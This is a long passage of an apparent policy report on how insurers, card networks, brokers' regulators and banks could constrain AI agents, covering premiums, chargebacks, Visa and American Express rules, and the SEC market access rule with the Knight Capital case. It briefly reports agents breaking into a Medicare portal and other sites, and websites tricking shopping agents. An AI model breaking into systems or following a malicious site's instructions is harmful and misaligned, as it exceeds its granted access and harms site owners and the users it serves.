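In 2012, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can regulate behavior better than governments can. In a condensed version of their paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they stress that officials generally have no information advantage and aren't paid for performance. Insurers, by contrast, collect data on losses and lose money when they misjudge a risk. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, adds that competition is key to insurers' motivation to reduce risk.

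Trout and colleagues apply this idea to agents. The lead author's employer, AIUC, sells insurance and certification for agents, so it would gain business if insurers followed their proposal. The proposal has four main parts.

Insurers would begin with standards for what a safe agent needs. AIUC publishes one, AIUC-1, and revises it every quarter. Certification requires an audit and passing scores on tests that outside evaluators repeat quarterly. To limit false answers, for example, the standard requires filters that check whether an answer is based on source material, and citations that users can see.

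Testing would partly make up for insurers' lack of claims history. An insurer would measure how often an agent fails at ordinary work, then have specialists attack it to see how much damage it could do. Past claims are a poor guide because agents change so quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months.

The results would then affect the price. In their formula, the insurer multiplies the size, probability and volume of losses by factors for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses, and adds a profit margin. Suppose a bank's agent has a 2% chance per year of causing a $500,000 loss, for an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer multiplies this by 1.5 because banking is risky and by 1.25 for correlated losses. It wants a quarter of the premium as profit, so it charges $25,000. If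 the insurer also applies a factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, the premium falls to $20,000.

The bank then has a reason to buy a safeguard that costs $3,000 a year. The discount alone wouldn't persuade it to buy one that costs $8,000, even if that safeguard would spare strangers far larger losses. Actual discounts can be larger than in this example. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after safety inspections.

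Insurers would keep monitoring after they sell a policy, since a customer can change its agent the next day. Model providers and cloud companies could tell insurers which safeguards a customer had switched on and how often its agent took risky actions, such as moving money.

The most encouraging precedent comes from medicine. American malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to learn what was going wrong, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say experts widely regard the insurers' efforts as a major cause. But people harmed by an agent's small mistakes may neither notice nor sue, unlike the families of patients who die.

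Liability insurers have a reason to prevent harm only if someone can make their customers pay for it. Insurance probably won't work without liability behind it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have no interest in diffuse harms to society when nobody can sue over them.

### What cyber insurers did about security

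Insurance law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers' conditions do less good than they seem to, because they mostly prevent losses that insurance itself would otherwise cause. Insurance can make customers careless, a problem economists call moral hazard, and most conditions are there to limit it. Suppose a company would lose $1 million a year without insurance. Once insured, it takes less care and its losses rise to $1.3 million, until the insurer's conditions bring them down to $1.1 million. The conditions prevent $200,000 in losses, but losses are still $100,000 higher than if the company had never bought a policy.

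The history of cyber insurance supports some of this pessimism. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, find that insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' cyber risk over more than two decades. Companies hid incidents, so insurers had little data. Most insurers assessed security with long questionnaires, which missed important details such as how customers had configured their safeguards. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

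Schwarcz and Wolff also disagree with Ben-Shahar and Logue about competition, because an insurer that insists on a thorough inspection may lose the customer to one that only asks for a completed form. Testudo's promise to avoid invasive audits suggests that sellers of AI insurance already feel this pressure. Competition can still reward prevention if customers can see that it lowers their premiums, but the inspection is an immediate inconvenience and the savings may take years to appear.

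Defenders of insurance point to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers eventually required it, but say that acting earlier could have lessened the surge in ransomware. So insurers can make companies adopt a specific safeguard, though in this case they took heavy losses first.

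Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Part of this difference may arise because careful companies are more likely to buy insurance. They also find that the gap between the best and worst American cyber insurers widened during the ransomware surge, and attribute this partly to the security measures the better insurers required. Part of the gap could also come from insurers picking safer customers, which improves their accounts without making anyone safer.

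CSIS accepts much of the criticism but says that cyber insurers failed because they lacked shared incident data, common standards and ways to verify what customers told them. AI insurers could build these from the start. But each insurer would rather keep its own data while using everyone else's, which is the collective action problem Olson described. Major cyber insurers did not form a company to share data until 2021. Fire insurers overcame a similar problem through associations that already set their rates. American insurers can still legally pool claims data, but they have mostly chosen not to in new lines of business.

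### What insurers have demanded so far

There is little public evidence that insurers have made anyone's agent safer. The clearest demand comes from Beazley, a London insurer whose underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. AIUC-1 is the most explicit about safeguards, but a company can seek certification just to reassure its clients. No insurer is publicly known to have refused to cover an agent because it lacked a particular safeguard, but insurers turn applicants away privately, so such refusals may go unreported.

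Insurers also haven't campaigned visibly for a law on agents. Their best-documented request to government is for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that underwriting standards often act as "a form of guardrails", which is an argument for relying on insurers. Trout and colleagues, however, want governments to pass laws requiring companies to disclose severe AI incidents, as some already must for cyberattacks. But their report doesn't represent the views of the insurers and brokers that employ many of them.

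Insurers have lobbied for safety laws before. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, pressed for compulsory airbags, which reduced injuries that insurers had to pay for. A law requiring companies to disclose agent accidents would have mixed effects on insurers. Other companies' reports would give an insurer data it needs to price coverage for agents, but a report from its own customer could lead to a lawsuit that the insurer may have to pay for. Trout and colleagues note that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information for this reason.

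## How payment networks decide who pays for an agent's mistake

Insurers can exclude AI losses if their regulators agree. American banks have less freedom to refuse losses from card fraud, because Congress has made them bear most of those losses since 1970. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have added private rules for many other disputes between shoppers and merchants. These rules now help decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, which is one of the most ordinary kinds of harm it can do.

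### How banks came to fight fraud

During the 1960s, American banks mailed millions of credit cards to people who had not asked for them, and thieves stole some from mailboxes. In 1970 Congress banned unsolicited cards and capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. If a thief spent $1,000, the bank now had to absorb at least $950 or recover it from someone else. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 gave similar protection to people who paid electronically from a bank account. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, credits the act with giving people the confidence to switch from cash and checks to debit cards.

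Bearing the losses also gave banks a reason to prevent fraud. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, contrasted American and British banks in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), a study of fraud at cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks usually maintained that their systems could not be wrong, so customers had to prove otherwise. Anderson found that British banks had grown careless. In one fraud, thieves watched customers type their PINs, picked up discarded receipts that showed the full account number, and made copies of the cards. Two countries are a small sample, and British banks kept their fraud figures secret. Still, a bank that had to refund such thefts would probably have quickly stopped printing full account numbers on its receipts.

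Card networks can also move losses without an act of Congress. Issuing banks had usually paid for fraud with counterfeit cards in shops. In October 2015 the main US networks made merchants bear the loss if they could not read the chip on a chip card. Fuel stations had until 2021, because new pumps were expensive. Merchants bought new terminals, and Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters at those that upgraded. Some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips do not prevent.

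The 2015 rule worked because merchants could buy a terminal. A customer who uses an agent can set a spending limit, but only the developer can make the agent better at following instructions. If customers bear the losses, the developer has a reason to improve the agent only if they notice its mistakes and leave.

### Why an agent's purchase fits neither category

Card networks classify payments by who starts them. In a customer-initiated payment, the customer is present to approve the purchase. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the merchant charges a stored card with permission the customer gave earlier. Mastercard requires these charges to carry a code that links them to the original approved payment, according to FBT Gibbons, an American law firm.

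Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a certain camera once the price drops below $400. Ten days later the agent finds one at a shop the customer has never used. The customer isn't there to approve the payment, and the shop has no earlier payment from the customer to link it to.

The mismatch makes some purchases fail. When someone pays online, the issuing bank's software may check up to 150 pieces of data, such as the device's location and the rhythm of typing. An agent running in a data center types nothing, so it looks suspicious. The software then typically asks for a one-time code, which the agent can't receive because it goes to the customer's phone. A bank that leaves its system unchanged avoids agents' mistakes by rejecting their purchases. Banks can also forbid customers to use their cards through agents, as the law firm Goodwin points out in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026).

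If a debit card payment goes through, the customer's rights depend on Regulation E, which implements the 1978 act. A customer who reports a theft within two business days loses at most $50, and one who reports it later can lose up to $500, or more after missing a 60-day deadline. But these limits cover only unauthorized transfers, which someone else makes without actual authority. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), from Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) holds a customer fully liable if they lend a card to a relative who spends more than agreed, until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use it.

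Lawyers disagree about how firmly this applies to software. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a customer who gives payment details to an agent is responsible for what it buys. Chargeflow calls the question open because it found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Goodwin's interpretation seems more likely to prevail if regulators do nothing, since the customer chose to give the agent access. Debit cardholders would then have less protection against an agent's wrong purchase than against theft.

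Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which has a looser test of authority, so an agent that exceeds its instructions may still count as authorized. However, credit cardholders can dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A successful dispute leads to a chargeback, in which the issuing bank refunds the customer and recovers the money through the network from the merchant's bank, which then takes it from the merchant. Banks therefore have less reason to worry about an agent's wrong purchases than about stolen cards.

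### Safeguards under construction

Networks and technology companies are building four main safeguards, which they often combine.

The first is registration. Visa requires companies that run shopping agents to register with it, and can disqualify them. According to Chargeflow's account of the October 2026 rulebook, these companies must verify a customer's identity before storing a card, buy only according to criteria the customer has set, and put an expiry date on the instructions. They must also keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents, as Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*.

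Limited payment tokens replace the card number with a code that works only under certain conditions. Visa binds each token to one agent. Stripe, a payments company, and OpenAI developed a token that works only at one merchant and for a set amount. Even if a malicious website tricks the agent, a thief can't use that token at another merchant.

Signed records show what the customer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses one digital signature for the customer's instructions and another for the contents of the cart. If the instructions say "no more than $150" and the cart comes to $300, software can catch the mismatch before anyone pays. Mastercard and Google developed a similar record called Verifiable Intent. These records help less when an agent stays within its limits but makes a poor choice, such as a $480 flight at four in the morning. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*,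 from TinyFish's technology newsletter, points out that the records preserve the order but not the agent's reasons for choosing it.

Spending limits and approvals are the simplest safeguard. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Users approve each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan. OpenAI also plans to offer spending limits and pre-approved purchases, which would let the agent buy without asking each time. Disputes over what the customer authorized will probably become more common once agents can do this.

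### What the networks have promised

Visa released its framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Its rules, as quoted by TinyFish, make the cardholder responsible for what the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Chargeflow reports that the October 24 edition still makes the cardholder responsible and adds no special procedure for disputing an agent's purchase. Visa also promises that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions, but this is little help if the agent's purchase counts as the cardholder's own. The responsibility clause can't override federal law, so credit cardholders keep their right to dispute goods they did not accept.

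Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents in April, when FBT Gibbons compared the two. Mastercard instead sets conditions through Agent Pay, a program in which registered agents pay with tokens. Its published principles call for clear instructions, secure payment details and an agent that others can verify, but don't specify who pays for a mistake. A spokesperson told Payments Dive, a trade publication, that customers should expect the same fraud protection and dispute resolution whether a person or an agent pays. That assurance doesn't settle what happens when an agent books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date, an example from Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh that part of the solution was "bringing humans back into the loop".

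American Express went further. On April 14, 2026, it promised to protect customers from charges that result from a registered agent's error. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* include several conditions:

- The customer must have a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent must be registered and use American Express's software kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions, and the purchase must differ from them.
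- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where possible.
- American Express may refuse a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

American Express's guarantee covers the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused. But the company says it will offer the guarantee "in the future", and reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

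American Express has a stronger reason than Visa to make such a promise. It issues cards, runs the network and signs up merchants, so it would pay for the guarantee and also profit from the extra purchases. Visa doesn't issue cards, so if it made the same promise, the banks that issue them would have to pay or Visa would have to compensate them. When an analyst asked about the American Express guarantee in April, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said it was early and Visa would "adapt and evolve" its rules. Payments Dive took this as a sign that Visa would offer similar protection, but Visa's October rules did not include it.

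### A $300 part

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a particular dishwasher pump for no more than $150. The agent pays $300 to an honest seller, who ships what the agent ordered. A token with a $150 limit would have blocked the payment, so assume no safeguard caught the error.

| Payment method | What the customer can do | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Visa credit card | Ask the seller for a refund, or dispute the purchase as goods the customer did not accept | The customer, or the seller if the dispute succeeds |
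| American Express card, once the guarantee takes effect | Try to return the pump, then claim any remaining cost | American Express, if the agent was registered and sent it the $150 limit |
| Debit card | Ask the seller for a refund; the bank may treat the payment as authorized | The customer, unless the network's own dispute rules help |
| Stablecoin | Ask the seller for a refund | The customer, if the seller refuses |

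The same mistake could cost the customer nothing or $300, depending on how the agent paid. If the seller accepted the return but the customer paid $20 for shipping, American Express would owe only the $20. If the customer had asked for "a good pump at a fair price", American Express could reject the claim.

None of the four methods automatically makes the agent's developer pay. A customer could sue the agent's provider, but few people would sue over $150. Goodwin expects courts to decide such disputes case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Such a rule would put the cost on the party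 that can improve the agent, much as the 2015 rule put it on merchants that could buy terminals.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, designed a protocol called x402 that lets agents pay with stablecoins. A website requests payment, the agent sends a signed transfer, and the payment settles at once. Neither the customer nor a bank has a right to reverse it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but FBT Gibbons notes that most do so only when a court or government asks them to.

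Stablecoins let sellers avoid chargebacks and card fees. Suppose the pump seller pays $7 in card fees on a $300 sale and offers a $4 discount for paying in stablecoins. An agent told to find the lowest price would take the discount. The customer would save $4 but lose the right to dispute the purchase, perhaps without knowing it. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose new payment systems in this way. The risk is real, though the association's members earn money from card payments and so have a financial interest in raising it.

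Card companies are also preparing to use stablecoins themselves. In June, Visa (2026) announced new stablecoin services for settlement, the transfer of money between financial companies after a sale. Luke Gebb, an executive at American Express, told Fortune that stablecoins are more useful for settlement than for payments. A network can settle in stablecoins and still let customers dispute purchases, so the danger comes from payments that bypass the card network.

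### How much safety a network wants

Card networks earn more when people make more payments, so they want customers to trust agents. But safeguards can also discourage purchases. Goodwin notes that making users review a merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make agents less attractive.

Suppose agents make one million purchases a month through a network that earns 20 cents on each, and their mistakes cost customers and merchants $2 million. A confirmation step would prevent $1.5 million of those losses but lead customers to abandon one purchase in ten. The network would lose $20,000 a month in fees and save nothing, because it doesn't bear the losses. It would still want the confirmation step if mistakes were deterring more than a tenth of purchases. A network therefore has more reason to care about mistakes that customers notice and blame on agents than about other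 mistakes.

At present, customers are wary enough of agents to make protecting them profitable. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh cites a survey in which 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, but 95% had at least one concern. Half said that fraud protection would increase their trust. Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor that ran the survey and sells tools for detecting agents. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, Kubinec (2026) reports that Gebb gave a similar reason for the American Express guarantee, saying that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring more transactions.

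Announcing the guarantee also risked little money, since there had probably been as many press releases as transactions, according to Gebb. By July agents were making live purchases with Visa cards from more than 30 European issuers, though at only four merchants. These numbers are too small to show how networks will respond to many disputes. Networks may also relax their safeguards once customers are used to agents.

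Customers may accept safeguards that still leave them with all the risk. Robinhood, a brokerage app, launched an agentic credit card and agentic trading in May 2026. Its agent accounts keep money separate and have spending limits and an off switch. But under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", American Banker reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

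Networks also gain from deciding which agents may pay. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes this as increasingly the most valuable position in payments between businesses. A network can disqualify an agent, which gives it far more influence over agents than most insurers have. But it could also use this power to keep out agents that send payments elsewhere, and FBT Gibbons expects antitrust questions about who controls access. A network's influence is also limited to payments, so it couldn't have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, which didn't buy anything.

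### Objections from merchants and consumer groups

Merchants object that they may have to pay for mistakes they neither made nor could have prevented. The American Express guarantee covers the cardholder, but Suresh points out that it doesn't settle which losses the merchant must cover. Issuers tend to side with the cardholder when there is no signed record of the instructions. A customer who simply regrets a purchase could claim that the agent acted outside its instructions, and the merchant would have little evidence to disprove the claim. Merchants with too many chargebacks face penalties or can lose their ability to accept cards.

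Large merchants can require by contract that the company behind the agent cover such losses, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power, as Goodwin notes. Merchants therefore have a strong interest in signed records and in knowing which agent placed an order, and less interest in a rule that gives customers generous refund rights.

Consumer groups want more than refunds. *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents*, published by the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, describes a meeting whose participants wanted people to have detailed control over agents and an easy way to withdraw permission. They also worried about "permission fatigue", in which users approve requests without reading them. Safeguards that depend on approval can then fail, because a tired customer may approve the $300 pump. In *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, Consumer Reports also asks whether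 agents will serve their users or become "sophisticated sales funnels". Networks have little reason to stop an agent from steering a customer to a more expensive product if the customer never disputes the purchase.

### Private rules or public law

Card networks have not visibly campaigned for a law on agents' purchases. McInerney spoke of changing Visa's own rules with industry-wide agreement. The Consumer Bankers Association acknowledges that Regulation E may leave customers liable for agents' expensive mistakes, but says new laws are unlikely soon and "may be unnecessary". It suggests that the industry consider private network rules covering developers, merchants and banks. Such rules could work faster than legislation and reach developers that federal payment law largely misses. They would also let the industry decide how much protection customers get. The gap in Regulation E favors banks,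 so their trade group has little reason to ask Congress to close it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, has asked the CFPB to close part of the gap by letting customers who use approved agents keep their right to have errors corrected. It argues that rules written for humans will slow the adoption of agents. But Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

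Europe may act first. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let consumers choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, some, or none. An agent's provider would also have to disclose any payment it receives for suggesting a purchase and get the consumer's approval. These disclosure and approval rules would address the steering problem, which chargebacks don't address. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed to the proposal.

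In the United States, pressure may come from the states. In June the acting head of New York's financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, said that the agency was examining who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* predicts that the regulator will look to the banks and lenders it supervises, because it has no direct authority over merchants. If New York made banks refund agents' mistakes, the banks would have a reason to demand better agents, just as they had a reason to demand better card security after 1970. They could also refuse agents' payments, whereas the 1970 law gave them little reason to refuse payments from ordinary customers.

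## How brokers were made to check automated trades

Banks began to fight card fraud once Congress made them pay for it, but liability wasn't enough to make every stockbroker check automated trades. An American broker is responsible for every trade made on an exchange in its name, yet by 2009 some brokers let customers' computers trade in their names without any checks. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, banned the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Nearly all the brokers, exchanges and trading firms that wrote to the SEC about the rule supported its aim.

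### Naked access

Only registered brokers can join a US stock exchange. Anyone else, such as a hedge fund, has to trade through a member broker, and each order carries that broker's identifying code. Traditionally, orders passed through the broker's own systems, where the broker could stop them. But some trading firms ran programs that reacted within a thousandth of a second, and checks slowed them down, so brokers began letting these firms send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's code. When nobody screened the orders on the way, people in the industry called this "naked access".

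The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which accompanied the final rule, cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of US stock trading. Lime Brokerage, a broker that provided electronic access, gives a range of 10% to 38% in its letter to the SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

A firm could also earn more by trading under a large broker's code. According to figures from Lime, in March 2010 Nasdaq paid its members a rebate on the shares they added through orders that other traders could accept. Members that added more than 95 million shares a day received $0.00295 a share, and those that added fewer than 20 million received $0.002. At these rates, a firm adding 10 million shares would earn $20,000 a day on its own, or up to $29,500 under a large broker's code.

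A program could place more than 1,000 orders a second. In the SEC's example, a faulty program keeps ordering 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million, and the broker is responsible for them. Smaller errors had already happened. On September 30, 2008, mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. In 2009 the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit.

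The broker bore the first loss from such an error, but investors could also sell at a false price or have the exchange cancel a trade they were relying on. Investors were diffuse victims, because each had only a small chance of a loss and couldn't tell which orders had gone unchecked.

As Olson would have predicted, few of them took part. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule*, an index of letters and meetings, lists a few private individuals alongside Morgan Stanley, Barclays Capital and a group of trading firms. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds and so indirectly many small savers, supported the rule's aim but worried that brokers would see the funds' confidential trades.

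### The proposal and the flash crash

In January 2010 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that still permitted naked access (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Broad Changes for Broker-Dealers with Direct Access to ATSs*, 2010). At about the same time, the SEC proposed a much stricter rule of its own. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared naked access to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license" and said that under the proposal the owner would have to stay in the car and make sure the driver followed the rules (Langton, *Proposed SEC rule targets unfiltered access to exchanges*, 2010).

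On May 6, after most of the comment letters had arrived, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered, in what became known as the flash crash. In a joint report, the SEC and the futures regulator traced the crash to a program that a large investor was using to sell stock-index futures. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Naked access doesn't appear to have caused the crash.

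The SEC cited the crash as an example of how quickly a shock could spread. On November 3 it adopted the rule largely as proposed. The crash may have made the rule harder to delay, but it can't explain the industry's support, most of which came before it.

### Why careful brokers could gain from a rule

According to the SEC, some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of its risks, but competition might force them to offer it anyway. Suppose a trading firm pays its broker $1.2 million a year and will leave if checks slow down its orders. Without checks, the broker has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $200 million to an error, which is an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The broker is therefore $1 million a year better off dropping the checks than losing the customer. This is true even if the same error would cost other investors $2 billion, because the broker wouldn't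 pay for their losses.

A careful broker can avoid the risk by turning the customer away, but the customer then goes to a rival and investors are no safer. If every broker has to check orders, the customer can't avoid the delay by switching, so the careful broker can check orders without losing the customer.

Some of the letters fit this explanation. Wedbush Securities, a broker, wanted certain filters applied to all orders so that nobody could trade faster by skipping them. GETCO, a large high-speed trading firm, argued in its *Comments Regarding Securities Exchange Act Release No. 61379* (2010) that unregistered trading firms posed the same risks as registered brokers and should have the same obligations. GETCO would have gained from more checks on its unregistered rivals. Still, the SEC did not name the careful brokers it had in mind, and companies seldom tell a regulator that they want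 a rule because it would hurt a competitor.

Many supporters wanted someone else to do the checking. Hamilton (2010) reports that Wedbush and another broker, Penson, thought exchanges were better placed to monitor orders. Lime called the danger "too large to ignore" but wanted brokers to be able to divide the duties among themselves by contract. The brokers' trade body, SIFMA (2010), supported the principle but asked the SEC not to adopt the rule until it had resolved a long list of complications.

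The exchange BATS called the proposal "too far-reaching", according to The TRADE's *SEC’s ‘naked’ access ban risks reduced liquidity*. BATS expected repeated checks on the same order to raise costs and reduce trading, from which exchanges earn fees. Fortis Clearing warned that some trading would move abroad if the United States acted alone.

In one important concession, the SEC let a broker assign some legal checks by written contract to another registered broker that knew the customer better, but the first broker remained responsible for them. The SEC refused to shift the main duty to exchanges. Brokers already had licenses they could lose, were already responsible for the trades, and could block an order before it reached the market. Through brokers, the SEC could also control the orders of trading firms that had no US license, and it didn't need a new act of Congress.

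Large brokers had another reason to accept the rule, because a broker with many customers can bear its costs more easily. The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers a total of about $113 million a year, or $82,000 each on average, while Wedbush put the cost of suitable systems at more than $2 million a year for one company. The SEC acknowledged that small brokers might have to merge and that trading could become more expensive, but considered that the protection for investors justified this.

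### What the rule requires

A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. It could split a limit across exchanges, for example by dividing a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five. Its systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed a limit. Unfilled orders count toward the limit because a program can place thousands in a few seconds, but the broker may discount those unlikely to result in a trade.

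The systems must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The SEC's example is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive" control of these checks. It may use software from an exchange or another independent supplier if it examines whether the software works. It may not rely on software that the customer built, because the customer would be policing itself. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Several brokers called the certification burdensome, but the SEC kept it to make senior managers responsible.

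### Knight Capital

The rule took effect in July 2011, although the SEC postponed some parts after trade bodies asked for more time. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million through an error that lasted about 45 minutes. Knight had itself sought some new rules after the flash crash, when GETCO, Virtu Financial and Knight Capital (2010) jointly proposed new duties for market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares.

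Knight had been updating its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to exchanges, for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one of eight servers when copying over the new code, and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.

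When the market opened, orders for the new program activated the old code on the eighth server. An earlier change to the router prevented the old code from detecting when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which made the problem worse.

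The router sent about four million orders while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Courthouse News reports that Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

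Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions. But its risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. To enforce the limit, someone had to notice a problem and stop the orders by hand. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately.

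In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges, the first under the rule (SEC 2013). The SEC found that Knight's safeguards and its reviews of them were inadequate. It also faulted the chief executive's certificate, which did not state that the controls complied with the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost. The risk of that loss hadn't persuaded Knight to connect its limit, so the risk of a much smaller penalty probably wouldn't have either. An outside test of the controls before August 2012 might have revealed that the limit wasn't connected.

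The failure at Knight also supports the SEC's decision to cover more than naked access. Knight was a registered broker sending orders through its own systems, so a ban on naked access alone would not have applied to it. The Security Traders Association of New York had called the wider rule duplicative, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange had questioned the need for it.

A broker can benefit from a rule that restrains its rivals and still be tempted to break it. Wedbush had wanted filters on all orders, but the SEC accused it of violating the rule by letting thousands of anonymous foreign traders send orders directly to US markets between July 2011 and January 2013, according to Advanced Trading. Wedbush later admitted wrongdoing in a settlement.

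### How AI agents differ

An AI agent that trades on a US stock exchange has to go through a broker, so the market access rule already covers its orders. But the rule's financial limits mainly protect the broker and the market. If an agent misreads its instructions and puts $5,000 of a customer's savings into the wrong company, the order will probably be within every limit.

Most of what agents do doesn't have to pass through a licensed company. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, needed only an internet connection. A card network can block an agent's payment, and a cloud company can shut down an agent that runs on its computers, but neither has a broker's legal duty to check each action beforehand.

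Stock orders are also unusually easy to check, because a computer can compare a price and a quantity with a limit almost instantly. A similar rule could limit how much an agent spends or how many records it deletes. It would work less well for an email that reveals a trade secret, because that email may look much like any other.

Brokers were already responsible for their customers' trades when the SEC acted, but lawyers still disagree about who should pay for many of the mistakes that AI agents make. Until the law or a contract settles this, a careful gatekeeper has less to gain from a rule that requires its rivals to be careful too.

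Regulators can also trace a bad trade more easily than most agent errors. Knight's failure was obvious within minutes, and each order carried a broker's code. Regulators still had to use brokers' records to work out which customer had placed an order, so GETCO wanted every trading firm to have its own code. By contrast, an agent that breaks into a website may leave nothing to identify its developer, and OpenAI took months to discover some of its own agents' break-ins.

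## What banks, companies and governments demand of the agents they deal with

In October 2026, several of the largest American banks began keeping customers' AI agents out of online accounts. A US broker must check every order that reaches an exchange under its identifying code, but no similar rule requires banks to check what a customer's agent does in an account. Banks, other companies and governments also buy agents for their own use, and they can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier accepts their conditions.

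### Banks shut out customers' agents

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and book travel. Users can connect their bank accounts to it through Plaid, a company that passes financial data to apps, and ask about their balances and investments. Some agents log in to a bank's website with the customer's password.

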